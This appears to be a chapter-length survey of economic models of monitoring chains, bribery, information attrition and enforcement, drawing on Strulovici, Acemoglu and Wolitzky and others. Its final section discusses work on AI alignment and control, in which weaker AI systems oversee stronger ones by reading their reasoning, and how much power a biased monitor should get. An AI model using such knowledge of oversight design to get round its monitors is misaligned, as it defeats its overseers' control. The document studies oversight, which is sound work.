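Monitors in Strulovici's chain can take bribes and accuse people without proof. Suppose a waiter may have stolen from the till. Bob, the first monitor, can investigate at a cost *c*. If the waiter is guilty, Bob finds proof with probability *λ*. Bob then either accuses the waiter or says he found nothing, which ends the matter. If Bob accuses the waiter, Carol investigates whether Bob had proof. If she accuses Bob of making it up, a third monitor investigates her, and so on. An accusation without proof counts as wrongful even if the accused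 is guilty.

Monitor *n* receives a reward *Rₙ* for accusing the person before him, who pays a fine *Pₙ₋₁*. The fine stands even if a later monitor says that the accusation was false. Let *δₙ₊₁* be the probability that the next monitor will make an accusation whatever the evidence. A monitor with proof of wrongdoing will refuse every bribe only if

*Rₙ* ≥ *Pₙ₋₁* + *δₙ₊₁Pₙ*.

A monitor's reward must cover the fine the guilty person would pay to avoid, as in the earlier two-person case, plus the fine the monitor can expect from a false accusation. Suppose Carol can prove that Bob made up his story, and he faces a $100 fine. If there is a 10% chance that the next monitor will falsely accuse Carol, which would cost her $120, her reward must be at least $112.

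When this condition holds, each monitor has four strategies. In the table, *R* and *P* are his own reward and fine, and *γ* is the probability that the person he is checking did wrong. *β* is the probability that the next monitor investigates and tells the truth, and *δ* is the probability that the next monitor makes an accusation regardless.

| Strategy | What the monitor does | Expected payoff |
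|---|---|---|
| Truthful investigation | Investigates and accuses only if he finds proof | *λγ*(*R* − *δP*) − *c* |
| Blind accusation | Accuses without looking | *R* − (*λβ* + *δ*)*P* |
| Switching | Investigates, then accuses whatever he finds | *λγ*(*R* − *δP*) − *c* + (1 − *λγ*)[*R* − (*λβ* + *δ*)*P*] |
| Closing | Says he found nothing, without looking | 0 |

### Why the rewards must grow

Strulovici proves that no monitor in a chain without bribes ever investigates truthfully if detection is imperfect and rewards are capped.

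1. *Blind accusation must not pay.* If *R* is greater than (*λβ* + *δ*)*P*, a blind accusation earns more than closing the case, and switching earns more than investigating truthfully. The monitor then always makes an accusation. Truthful investigation therefore requires *Rₙ* ≤ (*λβₙ₊₁* + *δₙ₊₁*)*Pₙ*.

2. *Failure spreads backwards.* If the next monitor never investigates truthfully, a monitor's prospects don't depend on whether he had proof. He then has no reason to pay for an investigation, and neither does anyone before him.

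3. *The next monitor must investigate often enough.* An honest monitor spends *c* on looking. A blind accuser saves that money but risks an extra fine, with probability *λβₙ₊₁*, if the next monitor finds him out. Comparing the two payoffs shows that honesty is worthwhile only if *βₙ₊₁* ≥ *c*/*Pₙ*.

4. *The conditions together force rewards upwards.* The next monitor's reward must be at least *Pₙ*, or he would take a bribe to hide a false accusation. Replacing *Pₙ* by *Rₙ₊₁* in the first step gives *Rₙ* ≤ (*λβₙ₊₁* + *δₙ₊₁*)*Rₙ₊₁*. Since *β* and *δ* can't add up to more than 1, the bracket is at most 1 − (1 − *λ*)*βₙ₊₁*. If no reward can exceed *R̄*, the third step also means that *βₙ₊₁* is at least *c*/*R̄*. Therefore

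*Rₙ₊₁* ≥ *G* × *Rₙ*, where *G* = 1/[1 − (1 − *λ*)*c*/*R̄*].

*G* is greater than 1 whenever *λ* is less than 1, so the rewards eventually pass any ceiling.

Suppose an investigation costs $1, finds proof of wrongdoing half the time, and no reward can exceed $100. Then *G* is 1/0.995, and rewards must rise by about 0.5% a round. They start at $1 or more, since a smaller reward wouldn't cover the cost of investigating, and they pass the $100 limit within roughly 920 rounds. The monitor then has no reason to be honest, so the one before him doesn't either, and so on back to Bob. A real case would almost never go through 920 rounds of accusations, but Bob's incentives depend on what would happen if it did.

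The required growth is in fact much faster, because the fourth step leaves out the risk of false accusations. If *Rₙ* must be at least *Pₙ₋₁* + *δₙ₊₁Pₙ* but no more than (*λβₙ₊₁* + *δₙ₊₁*)*Pₙ*, then

*Pₙ* ≥ *Pₙ₋₁*/(*λβₙ₊₁*).

A monitor's expected loss from lying must at least equal the bribe the person before him could offer. In the example, the next monitor discovers at most half of all lies, so each fine must be at least double the last. If the first fine is $1, the fines pass $100 after seven rounds. Levine and Modica's ring can use the same $100 punishment in every round because its members can't take bribes or make up results.

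Under these assumptions, Strulovici's answer to the question of who will guard the guardians is "no one".

### Which assumptions matter?

Perfect detection slows the growth in fines but doesn't stop it. Strulovici's proof no longer applies if *λ* is 1, because *G* is then also 1. Fines could stay level if every monitor were certain to investigate truthfully, but then no accusation would be false and nobody would spend $1 looking for a lie. With a $100 ceiling, at least one accusation in a hundred must be false for looking to be worth $1. Monitors must therefore lie now and then, which keeps *β* below 1, so the last inequality still makes the fines grow, though very slowly.

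The result depends heavily on the rule that a monitor who reports nothing faces no further questions. Strulovici also considers a chain that checks silent monitors. A monitor who hides evidence for a bribe then risks a fine, so a smaller reward can keep him honest. If the probabilities of catching a false accuser and of catching a monitor who wrongly kept silent add up to less than one, fines must still grow without limit along some path. If both are 50%, the proof no longer rules out truthful monitoring. But it may be hard to catch more of the monitors who wrongly keep silent, because a monitor who kept quiet for money looks much like one who searched honestly and found nothing.

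A *trusted last monitor* ends the chain, and she is most useful near the bottom of it. Suppose the waiter faces a $100 fine and every monitor, including the trusted one, finds half of all wrongdoing. If she checks Bob, who monitors the waiter, Bob's fine must be at least $200. If she instead checks Carol, who checks Bob, Carol's fine must be at least $400. With five self-interested monitors between her and the waiter, the last of them must face a fine of at least $3,200. Adding layers beneath an honest auditor therefore gains nothing.

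*Several monitors in each layer* may work better than several layers. Mishra compares the corrupt superior with a second corrupt inspector who works alongside the first and may also catch the factory. With a $200 reward, a single inspector can get a $600 bribe. If there is a 50% chance that a colleague will demand money too, the factory will pay the first inspector only $450. He will refuse any bribe if his reward is more than $600, whereas with an endless chain of corrupt superiors the reward would have to be $667. This works only if the two inspectors don't collude, and paying both may cost more than the reduction in bribery is worth. Strulovici agrees that extra monitors in a layer could make collusion harder, but points out that somebody must then decide what to conclude from their findings.

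The theorem is most vulnerable to *costly bribes*, which are worth less to the monitor than they cost the payer. Strulovici assumes the two amounts are equal. If each dollar paid is worth only *k* dollars to the monitor, the inequality becomes *Pₙ* ≥ *kPₙ₋₁*/(*λβₙ₊₁*), and fines can stay the same from layer to layer if *k* is small enough.

For example, suppose a dollar in bribes is worth 40 cents to a monitor, while detection and the cost of looking are as before. Every monitor can then have a reward of $6 and a fine of $10, however long the chain. Each investigates truthfully 80% of the time and accuses blindly 20% of the time, so half of all accusations are false. An honest investigator finds proof one time in four. The proof is worth $4 to him, the $6 reward minus a one-in-five risk of a $10 fine, so on average he earns back the $1 he spent looking. A blind accuser gets $6 but has a 60%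 chance of paying $10, so he also breaks even. The largest bribe anyone would offer is $10, which is worth $4 to the monitor, the same as the proof. The monitors therefore have no reason to change what they do, but with half the accusations false, the chain is still a poor guide to the truth.

### When the evidence runs out

Strulovici's earlier paper, *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model without bribes. Investigators study the same fact one after another, and each reports in public. Strulovici even assumes that society can promise them any rewards and punishments within fixed limits and always deliver them. The difficulty is *information attrition*, meaning that evidence becomes scarcer as people investigate.

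In the earlier example of the two blood-testing laboratories, nobody can contradict the second laboratory, because it uses up the last sample. If it gains by accusing or clearing the athlete, it can safely do so. If it gains nothing either way, it has no reason to pay for the test. Its report is then no check on the first laboratory, which has no reason to be careful either.

A larger supply of blood doesn't help if it has a known limit. With 1,000 samples, the laboratory that uses the last one can't be motivated to test it, so the laboratory before it can't be either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier laboratory. All 1,000 samples therefore go untested. Strulovici calls this "virtual" attrition, because the prospect of running out of evidence is enough to stop anyone from using it.

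Even if the amount of evidence has no fixed limit, the chance of finding more must stay high enough for laboratories to report honestly. Suppose a test costs $1 and a laboratory's best and worst outcomes differ by $100. Testing can pay only if there is at least a 1% chance that a later laboratory will find something that bears on its report. Strulovici proves that honest reporting is impossible if the chance of finding enough further evidence falls too low at any stage. But honest reporting can be possible if the chance of at least one more discovery stays the same after every discovery.

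Evidence that never runs out is better still. For example, anyone can reread a mathematical proof, and physicists can measure the electron's mass as often as they like. Strulovici shows that self-interested investigators can then get as close to the truth as society wants, if the rewards and punishments are large enough. An investigator is rewarded if later reports settle on his answer and penalized if they settle on the opposite one. For a surprising result, the reward for being right is large and the penalty for being wrong is mild, because investigators would otherwise do better to repeat what everyone already believed.

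Many investigations into wrongdoing are more like the blood test. In 1933, a fire destroyed the German parliament building, and the Nazis used it to justify arresting communists. A court convicted Marinus van der Lubbe, who was beheaded the following year. All but one of the Nazi stormtroopers who had allegedly helped set the fire died in a purge. The historian Fritz Tobias wrote articles that convinced others van der Lubbe had acted alone, but he hid a 1955 statement by a former stormtrooper that contradicted this account. The statement became public only in 2019, too late to question its author or the other suspects.

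Technology can preserve evidence, but it also makes evidence easier to fake. A laboratory can copy DNA so that others can retest it, but if it copies DNA that never came from the crime scene, later tests of the copies will all agree on the wrong result.

The problem also remains when witnesses learn something without effort. Strulovici extends the impossibility result to witnesses who have private reasons to prefer one story to another, as long as each discovery makes it more likely that no evidence is left to find.

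Some solutions described earlier avoid these conditions. Rahman's principal knows the truth because she staged the misconduct herself, but nobody can stage a crime that has already happened. Two laboratories could test their samples at the same time and earn a reward for agreeing, but the authority that compares the results might secretly tell them what to say, so someone would have to monitor the authority too.

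The remaining option is to find investigators who care about the truth itself. Strulovici calls a prosecutor ethical if her preference for a conviction depends on whether the defendant is guilty, and non-ethical if she wants a conviction either way. Hurwicz requires more of his intervenors, who must also have the power to discipline others. One truthful investigator late in the sequence can be enough, because society can judge all the earlier reports against hers.

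The others don't have to be sure that she is honest. Suppose the first laboratory spends $10 on a test that always gives the right answer, and the athlete is as likely to be guilty as innocent. If the second laboratory is certain to be honest, a $20 reward for matching its report is enough to motivate the first to run the test. If there is only a 10% chance that the second is honest, and it otherwise tosses a coin, the reward must be $200. At a 1% chance, it must be $2,000. A small chance that one monitor is honest can therefore keep the others honest, but only if society can afford the rewards.

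Strulovici suggests several ways to make investigators care about the truth, including ethical education, careful selection, and letting them profit when their findings are correct. Juries of ordinary citizens are less expert, but their interests are closer to society's. Professional oaths may also help, and Strulovici expects them to be most common where evidence is easily lost. For instance, witnesses swear an oath in court, but physicists don't swear one before publishing a measurement that others can repeat.

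## What disciplines an enforcer with no superior?

If the last monitor in a chain isn't honest, the public may have to discipline him, as Hurwicz's voters do. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2020) studies an *enforcer* with no superior, whose task is to punish wrongdoers even though doing so is a burden to him. He does his job because he benefits when other people cooperate, and they will stop cooperating if he neglects it.

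The model combines two ways of keeping order. *Community enforcement* deters misconduct with the threat that others will stop cooperating. Medieval Maghribi traders relied on it with their overseas agents, as did ranchers and landowners in twentieth-century Shasta County, California. *Specialized enforcement* leaves punishment to designated enforcers, such as police and courts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky ask which combination of the two gets people to cooperate most.

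### Three farmers and their thistles

Suppose Ed, Fay and Gus have neighbouring farms, and thistle seeds blow from each farm onto the others. If a farmer pulls up thistles at a cost to himself of *x*, each of the other two gains *f(x)*. Here *f(x)* = √*x*, with both amounts in hundreds of dollars, so $16 of work gives each neighbour $40, and $25 gives each $50.

The problem repeats every season. The *discount factor*, *δ*, is what a dollar next season is worth to the farmers today. It may be low because they are impatient or because they might move away. Here it is 0.2, so a dollar next season is worth 20 cents today, and a dollar the season after is worth 4 cents. A dollar every season, starting with the next one, is worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*), or 25 cents, today.

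Without an enforcer, the strongest threat the farmers have is that everyone will stop weeding for good as soon as anyone shirks. If each farmer has *k* neighbours, the most work this threat can sustain is the solution to

*x̂* = *δkf(x̂)*.

When each farmer has two neighbours, *x̂* is 0.16, or $16 of work. A farmer who shirks saves $16 this season. In every later season she is $64 worse off, because she loses $80 of benefits from her neighbours but saves her own $16 of work. Together, these later losses are worth $16 today, the same amount she saved by shirking.

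The farmers can see one another's fields. In a large population, where people see only their own dealings, the same threat works through *contagion*. Anyone who meets a shirker starts shirking too, and the shirking spreads this way until nobody cooperates.

### One punishment, then back to work

Now suppose Ed gives up weeding and becomes the enforcer. Once he has seen who weeded, he can punish a shirker, for instance by blocking the track she uses across his land. A punishment that lowers his payoff by *y* lowers hers by *g(y)*.

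Acemoglu and Wolitzky's central arrangement is the *one-time enforcer punishment equilibrium*. If Fay shirks, Ed punishes her once, and everyone goes back to normal the next season. If Ed fails to punish her, nobody ever weeds or punishes again. With *k* producers, the most work and punishment that this arrangement can sustain are given by

*x\** = *g(y\*)*

*y\** = [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] *kf(x\*)*.

The first equation sets what a producer saves by shirking equal to the harm she suffers from the punishment. The second sets what the enforcer saves by not punishing equal to what he would lose if the producers stopped work for good.

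If each dollar of Ed's effort hurts Fay by a dollar, *x\** and *y\** are both 0.25. Fay would save $25 by shirking and then suffer $25 of punishment. Punishing her would cost Ed $25, but if he didn't punish her, he would lose the $100 of benefits he gets from Fay and Gus each season, which is worth $25 today.

Each producer now does $25 of work instead of $16. The enforcer can support more work because he pays for punishment once and keeps the benefits of cooperation in every later season. Without him, each farmer must work every season to keep receiving the others' help. The enforcer's advantage therefore grows as people become more patient.

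### Why the others should carry on working

Adding a second punishment can weaken the first. Suppose that when Fay shirks, Ed punishes her and Gus also stops weeding for a season. Thistle seeds from Gus's farm then blow onto Ed's land as well as Fay's. Ed punishes Fay only because he expects to benefit from cooperation afterwards, and the thistles reduce that benefit, so he will do less to punish her.

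Suppose Fay has to weed next season as usual to make amends, while Gus does nothing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this arrangement *repentance*. At $25 of work, Fay loses $50 of benefits next season, which is worth $10 today. Ed loses the same $10, so he is willing to spend only $15 on punishing her instead of $25. If each dollar of his effort hurts Fay by a dollar, her total loss is $25 with or without repentance.

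In general, withdrawing a dollar of benefits from the wrongdoer hurts her by a dollar and cuts the enforcer's effort by a dollar. Withdrawal therefore weakens deterrence if a dollar of effort does more than a dollar of harm, and strengthens it if a dollar of effort does less. The table compares the two arrangements at different levels of effectiveness:

| Harm to Fay from each $1 of Ed's effort | Each producer's work if Gus carries on | Each producer's work if Gus stops for a season | Total gain per season for all three, under the better arrangement |
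|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $6.25 | $12.25 | $115.50 |
| $1 | $25 | $25 | $150 |
| $1.60 | $64 | $46.24 | $192 |
| $2 | $100 | $64 | $200 |

These examples assume that every dollar of punishment does the same harm. They are a limiting case of the general model, in which each further dollar does a little less harm than the last. When the harm done by each further dollar falls from above a dollar to below it, the best arrangement can be a mixture in which Ed punishes up to the point where one more dollar of effort would do only a dollar of harm, and Gus reduces his work for a season without stopping completely.

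Acemoglu and Wolitzky also prove that the enforcer should never spread a punishment over several seasons. A wrongdoer with punishment still to come would be less willing to return to work. Spreading it out would also help a producer who planned to shirk every season, because she would suffer less for each offence.

### Is the enforcer worth having?

With no enforcer, three farmers who all weed do $16 of work each and together gain $192 a season after subtracting the cost of that work. An enforcer who does only 50 cents of harm with each dollar he spends makes matters worse. Even with Gus's help, he can get only $12.25 of work from each producer, or about 0.12 in the units of the equations.

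If each dollar of effort does a dollar of harm, Fay and Gus work harder than before, but the group's total gain still falls from $192 to $150 a season because Ed has stopped weeding. The split is also very unequal: Ed gains $100, while Fay and Gus gain $25 each. When all three weeded, each gained $64. Making Ed the enforcer benefits the group only if a dollar of effort does more than $1.60 of harm.

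Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that an enforcer raises the maximum work each producer will do if people are patient enough, the group is large enough or punishment is effective enough. Size matters in the example too, because a larger group loses a smaller share of its labour when one member becomes the enforcer. If punishment does a dollar of harm for each dollar of effort, a group of seven farmers is large enough to benefit from an enforcer. Six producers and an enforcer gain $4,050 a season, compared with $4,032 for seven producers without one.

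Acemoglu and Wolitzky interpret the effectiveness of punishment as how cheaply and safely enforcers can investigate, catch and punish offenders, which has little to do with how cruel the punishment is. A police officer with a radio and good records can catch a thief more cheaply than a medieval sheriff could, and can watch more people at once. They suggest this is one reason modern societies rely more on specialized enforcement.

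### Shutting out only the wrongdoer

Gus can't let thistle seeds blow onto Fay's land without letting them blow onto Ed's. If the farmers instead helped one another with the harvest, Gus could refuse to help Fay while still helping Ed. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's extension of the model, this kind of *ostracism* takes the place of repentance. If nobody else loses anything when Fay is shut out, even an enforcer who does only 50 cents of harm with each dollar he spends can get $20.25 of work from each producer, which is more than the $16 each would do without him.

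Jackson and Xing (2019), in *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts*, also find that public punishment and ostracism can reinforce each other. In their model, people exchange some favours with their neighbours and trade with strangers in a market. The courts fine people who cheat strangers, and neighbours who hear about a conviction stop helping the cheat.

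Suppose it costs a trader $30 to do what he promised a stranger, and the fine for cheating is $100. The courts must catch at least 30% of cheats to deter him. If he would also lose his neighbours' future help, worth $200 to him, when they hear of a conviction, and they hear of about half of them, then a conviction costs him another $100 on average and the courts need to catch only 15% of cheats.

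This benefit depends on the neighbours believing the courts. When corrupt officials convict innocent people, a conviction becomes weaker evidence of cheating, and past a certain point the neighbours stop shunning those convicted. A court system that catches 15% of cheats would then suddenly fail to deter them. Jackson and Xing conclude that a small increase in corruption can make policing much less effective.

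Their courts have no motives, because society pays for a certain chance of catching cheats. Ostracism therefore can't discourage the enforcers, whereas in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model it could if it also reduced what the enforcers received.

### What if people see only part of what happens?

The farmers see everything. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider large populations in which people meet in random groups of producers and enforcers. They don't find the best arrangement for every pattern of information, but several results carry over.

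Suppose first that people see what happens in their own group, and perhaps in a few others at random. The threat against an enforcer is then weaker than the threat against a shirker under pure contagion, because the collapse of cooperation spreads more slowly. Under pure contagion, a person stops cooperating when she sees somebody shirk, but with enforcers she stops only if she also sees the shirker go unpunished. One-time punishment still supports more cooperation than contagion does if the punishment is effective enough, or if people are patient enough and enforcers can make punishments as harsh as they like by putting in more effort.

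The slow spread stops mattering if people also know what happened in the most recent group of each person they meet. If an enforcer let a shirker off, the producers at his next meeting would already know and would stop cooperating. If producers do enough work under this arrangement, one-time punishment can support as much cooperation as when everyone sees everything.

Sharing information among enforcers helps make one-time punishment the best arrangement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove this for enforcers who know everything that has happened, as members of a well-organised police force might, while producers know only about recent meetings. The result holds only if punishment is effective enough and producers do not treat people differently based on who they are.

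When producers know more than enforcers, a more unusual scheme can do slightly better. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, if a producer shirks three times in a row in front of the same fellow producer but different enforcers, the fellow producer stops cooperating for good and the enforcer also punishes the shirker. The enforcer is willing to punish her only because he doesn't know about her earlier offences and expects cooperation to continue. Cooperation rises from 493.827 to 493.830, a gain of less than one part in 100,000.

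A stronger argument for enforcers is that people make mistakes. Under pure contagion, one person's lapse can end cooperation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Ioan Lewis's study of Somalia, where small offences could start major feuds or even wars between tribes. With an enforcer, cooperation can collapse only if someone lapses and the enforcer then fails to respond. If each slips one time in a hundred, the chance of a collapse falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

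Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, study communities without enforcers in which a joint project can fail even though both partners did their best, and others see only that it failed. They find that such failures damage a community more than a pair of people who always deal with each other, because contagion spreads to people who did nothing wrong. If one honest project in nine fails, the community can't sustain any cooperation when cheating a partner earns a person over 50% more than cooperating. This limit assumes that partners never settle for an outcome when they could agree on one that is better for both.

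An enforcer may also fail despite trying, as when a constable searches for a thief and never finds him. If the public can't tell this from neglect, it will sometimes stop cooperating even though the constable did his best. Acemoglu and Wolitzky avoid this problem by assuming that people see exactly how severely an enforcer punished, and they leave imperfect observation to later work.

### A hierarchy with the public at the top

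Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe an extension with several levels of enforcers, because it would be absurd for a whole society to stop cooperating when one constable ignores a theft. First-level enforcers punish producers, second-level enforcers punish first-level enforcers who fail to do so, and so on. Only those at the top depend directly on the public's cooperation. Cooperation breaks down only if a constable and every level above him fail to act.

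Suppose Ed hires Hal, who has no farm, to punish shirkers. Hal gains nothing from the weeding, but he will spend up to $25 to punish Fay if Ed would otherwise do him $25 of harm. Ed will carry out that threat because his own $100 a season depends on it. Fear of a superior is therefore enough to motivate a lower-level enforcer, but the person at the top needs a stake in cooperation.

Strulovici reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about chains of monitors, but his monitors could make false accusations and sell their silence. In this hierarchy, everyone can see who shirked and who failed to punish, so nobody has to rely on a report. The hierarchy solves the problem of making people act on misconduct, which is easier than detecting it.

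Enforcers at the same level can also discipline one another. In another version of the model, an enforcer who fails to punish a shirker is punished by the other enforcers he meets in the next period. This version doesn't need the threat of a permanent collapse, although producers still have to stop work for that period before starting again.

### Does the enforcer need the public?

How much an enforcer will spend on punishment depends on what he would lose. If Ed's farm were half the size, so that he gained only half as much from his neighbours' weeding, he would be willing to spend less on punishing Fay. She and Gus would then work less, which would leave Ed with even less to lose. Even if Gus also stopped weeding for a season after Fay shirked, each of them would do at most $12.25 of work instead of $25, and the farmers would do better with no enforcer.

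Taxes can give an official a stake in keeping producers' trust. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that their enforcer could receive a share of what the producers make, so that his income falls if they stop trusting him. A ruler who lives on oil revenue or foreign aid has less to fear if the public refuses to cooperate.

A stake that depends on a promise may be worth little. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025) studies groups in which some members, the insiders, negotiate agreements that also affect outsiders. The insiders can't credibly promise an outsider anything beyond their next negotiation, because once they renegotiate they have no reason to honour it. If they renegotiate every period, they have to reward the outsider with direct payments. If Fay and Gus hired an enforcer from another village and promised him a share of all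 their future harvests, he might reasonably doubt he would get it. Ed is in a stronger position because he benefits automatically from the weeding as long as it continues.

Ed's stake doesn't protect him from bribery either. At $25 of work he is only just willing to punish Fay, so a small bribe would change his mind. Fay would be happy to pay it, because the end of cooperation would cost her $25 a season, worth $6.25 today, but she would avoid $25 of punishment. The equilibrium survives in the model because Fay can't buy a binding promise from Ed, who could take her money and still punish her. Real officials and offenders who deal with each other repeatedly may find ways to keep such promises. Experimenters have tested what happens when punishers can take bribes.

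### Will the public find out?

The public can withdraw its cooperation only if it learns that the enforcer has failed. His colleagues are often best placed to report the failure, but they may depend on him for their own safety.

*Interactions across multiple games* (Bendor, Bolte and colleagues, 2025) studies teams that can cooperate in both good and bad ways. Police partners protect each other in dangerous situations, and they may also keep quiet about each other's misconduct. An officer who reports a partner may get no help in the next emergency. Frank Serpico, a New York detective, helped expose police corruption in a 1970 newspaper article. The next year, he was shot during a drug raid, and he alleged that his colleagues had led him into danger.

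Suppose backing up a partner costs an officer the equivalent of $80 in risk, and staying silent about the partner's misconduct costs her $50. She will do either one if she would otherwise lose future help worth more than that cost. If the help is worth $100, she does both. If her chief changes partners more often, so that future help is worth only $70, she stops taking risks for her partner but still stays silent. The chief therefore can't find a rate of changing partners at which she backs her partner up but also reports misconduct.

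A $40 reward for reporting misconduct would raise the cost of silence to $90. If the chief then changed partners just often enough to make future help worth $85, the officer would back up her partner and also report misconduct. Bendor and colleagues show that an organisation can get both only if breaking ranks is more tempting in bad situations than in good ones, and if good situations are common enough. Otherwise it has to accept some corruption or do without teamwork.

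Giving somebody the power to alert the public creates a different danger, because he can threaten a false report to extort money. In *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, Barron and Guo (2020) consider an employer who deals with a series of workers. Each worker can tell later workers that the employer cheated him, and they will then refuse to work hard for her. This should make her pay people who work hard. But a worker can also do nothing and threaten to report her unless she pays him anyway. If a bad report would cost her $100, a worker can demand up to $100 whether or not he has done any work, so nobody works.

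An enforcer is open to the same kind of extortion. If the public will abandon Ed on Fay's word, she can neglect her thistles and threaten to accuse him of taking bribes to let Gus off. Barron and Guo find that checking whether the employer paid usually doesn't help, because it doesn't show whether the worker deserved the money. Investigating the workers' effort does help, because it can give more power to those who worked. In Ed's case, the equivalent would be for the public to give less weight to accusations from people who had shirked.

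### Would people carry out the threat?

If Ed lets Fay off, she and Gus are supposed to stop weeding forever. Neither gains by weeding alone, so the collapse is an equilibrium. But it costs each of them $25 a season, and they could agree with Ed to forget what happened and carry on. If Ed expects them to forgive him, he has no reason to punish Fay, and if Fay expects to go unpunished, she has no reason to weed.

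Economists have raised the same objection to other collective punishments. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, note that a threat to expel a member is less believable when losing that member would hurt the group, but they show that ostracism can still work.

Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, offer a more general answer for communities in which people deal with one another in pairs. If everyone can see what everyone does, people can cooperate as much as they could if renegotiation were impossible. A wrongdoer has to help her next partner and get nothing in return, after which she is forgiven. Everyone else keeps cooperating in the meantime. The others don't want to cancel this punishment because they gain from it. When people see only their own dealings, the possibility of secret deals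 between partners reduces the value of cooperation, but only by a small share in large communities.

This answer doesn't transfer easily to Ed. A farmer can do penance by weeding for nothing, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcers can only punish, so they have no favours to offer. Ed could instead pay Fay and Gus a fine, which would give them a reason to hold out for the money before going back to work. Allowing such payments would relax the model's strict division between people who cooperate and people who punish.

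The farmers could also replace Ed with Gus and keep weeding. This threat is easier to believe, since the position would raise Gus's gain from $25 a season to $100. But it is also weaker, because Ed would still gain $25 a season from weeding. Losing his position would cost him $75 a season, worth $18.75 today, which is too little to make him spend $25 on punishing Fay. If replacement were the only threat, Ed could get only about $11 of work from each producer, less than the $16 each would do without him. Elections may therefore be a more credible way to discipline officials than a general collapse, but they work only if officials have enough to lose by leaving office.

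Acemoglu and Wolitzky interpret the collapse less literally, as a loss of trust in the law. People who no longer expect the police to act against cheats may each become more careful in their dealings, without agreeing on a punishment. No one has to carry out a threat, because each person is protecting himself. Such a collapse is also harder to reverse, because everyone must regain confidence that everyone else will cooperate.

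### When the enforcer abuses his power

In the model, an enforcer can misbehave only by failing to punish or by punishing the wrong amount. People also fear that enforcers will use their power to steal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that their results cover this danger too. The arrangement already gives enforcers the strongest possible reason to do their duty, so it should deter theft equally well, as long as the public can see a theft as easily as a failure to punish.

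Even the strongest threat the producers can make may be too weak to deter Ed. At $25 of work, he would lose future benefits worth $25 today if Fay and Gus stopped weeding. That is enough to stop him from taking a $20 tool from Fay's barn, but not from seizing her whole $500 harvest if he could. The producers can protect themselves only by keeping what he could seize at any one time below what he expects to gain from them in the future.

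An enforcer may also be able to avoid the collapse by force. The threat against Ed assumes that Fay and Gus are free to stop weeding. If Ed could force them to work after they had lost trust in him, he would no longer depend on their goodwill. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that the enforcers in their model could be a mafia as easily as an early form of state, and leave open how one might turn into the other.

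## How much discretion should a biased monitor have?

Ed was dangerous because he was strong enough to take what he wanted. A monitor without that strength can still misuse the power a principal gives him. Suppose Bob looks carefully, takes no bribes and understands exactly what an agent is trying to do, but wants a different outcome than Ann does. She could use his knowledge, but the more she lets him decide, the more he can pursue his own aims.

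Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask how much power to give a biased monitor. They write about AI, where developers hope to use weaker but more trustworthy systems to oversee stronger ones. The weaker system can't do the stronger one's work, but it may be able to tell what the stronger one is aiming at, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. They cite Hurwicz and Juvenal because the weaker system may be biased too.

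### A van on the seafront

Suppose Ann sends a food van to a seafront one kilometre long. The crowd is equally likely to gather anywhere along it, and only the driver can see where. Ann wants the van to park at the crowd. The driver wants to park a distance *b* east of the crowd, and Bob wants the van a distance *w* east of it. Bob knows the driver's bias *b*, but Ann knows only Bob's bias *w*.

All positions are in kilometres from the western end. If the crowd is at *θ* and the van parks at *a*, Ann loses (*a* − *θ*)², the driver loses (*a* − *θ* − *b*)² and Bob loses (*a* − *θ* − *w*)². Ann can give Bob one of three powers.

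- *Approve or reject.* Bob either lets the driver park anywhere or sends the van to the midpoint. Rejection costs Ann 1/12 on average. Bob approves if (*b* − *w*)² ≤ 1/12 + *w*², and Ann then loses *b*².
- *Limit the choices.* Bob decides where the driver may park. Let *d* = *b* − *w*. If *d* is between 0 and ½, Bob bars the driver from going east of 1 + 2*w* − *b*. If *d* is between −½ and 0, he bars him from going west of 2*w* − *b*. In both cases Ann loses *d*² − (4/3)|*d*|³ + 2*wd*(1 − 2|*d*|) + *w*² on average. If the gap is ½ or more, Bob fixes the van at ½ + *w*, and she loses 1/12 + *w*².
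- *Set the rewards.* Bob decides what the driver gains or loses by parking at each place. He charges him 2(*b* − *w*) per kilometre east, which makes the driver park at *θ* + *w*. Ann loses *w*².

Each power includes the one before it, since Bob can forbid a place by attaching an enormous penalty to it. More power therefore never makes Bob worse off, but it can harm Ann. Suppose Bob's bias is 0.1, and the driver's bias is 0.3 with probability *p* and otherwise zero. Ann's losses are then:

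| Bob's power | Driver has no bias | Driver's bias is 0.3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09*p* |
| Limit the choices | 0.0027 | 0.0633 | 0.0027 + 0.0607*p* |
| Set the rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If *p* is below about 0.09, Ann should let Bob do no more than approve or reject. If *p* is between about 0.09 and 0.12, she should let him limit the driver's choices, and if it is higher, she should let him set the rewards.

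If the driver has no bias, Bob can't improve the outcome and may make it worse. If he can approve or reject the driver's choice, he approves it and the van parks at the crowd. If he can set limits, he bars the driver from the first 200 metres, which pushes the van east whenever the crowd is in that stretch. If he can set rewards, he makes the driver park 100 metres too far east every day.

If the driver is biased, Bob's power becomes more useful. Bob approves this driver too, because the driver parks only 200 metres from where Bob wants him, but Ann would lose slightly less by sending the van to the midpoint. If Bob can set limits, he bars the driver from the last 100 metres. Ann would have barred him from the last 300, which would have reduced her loss to 0.054. If Bob can set rewards, he cuts the driver's error from 300 metres to 100.

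A more biased monitor should have less power. If there is a 5% chance that the driver is biased, Ann should let Bob set the rewards only if his own bias is below about 58 metres. If his bias is between 58 and 83 metres, she should let him set limits, and if it is larger, she should let him only approve or reject.

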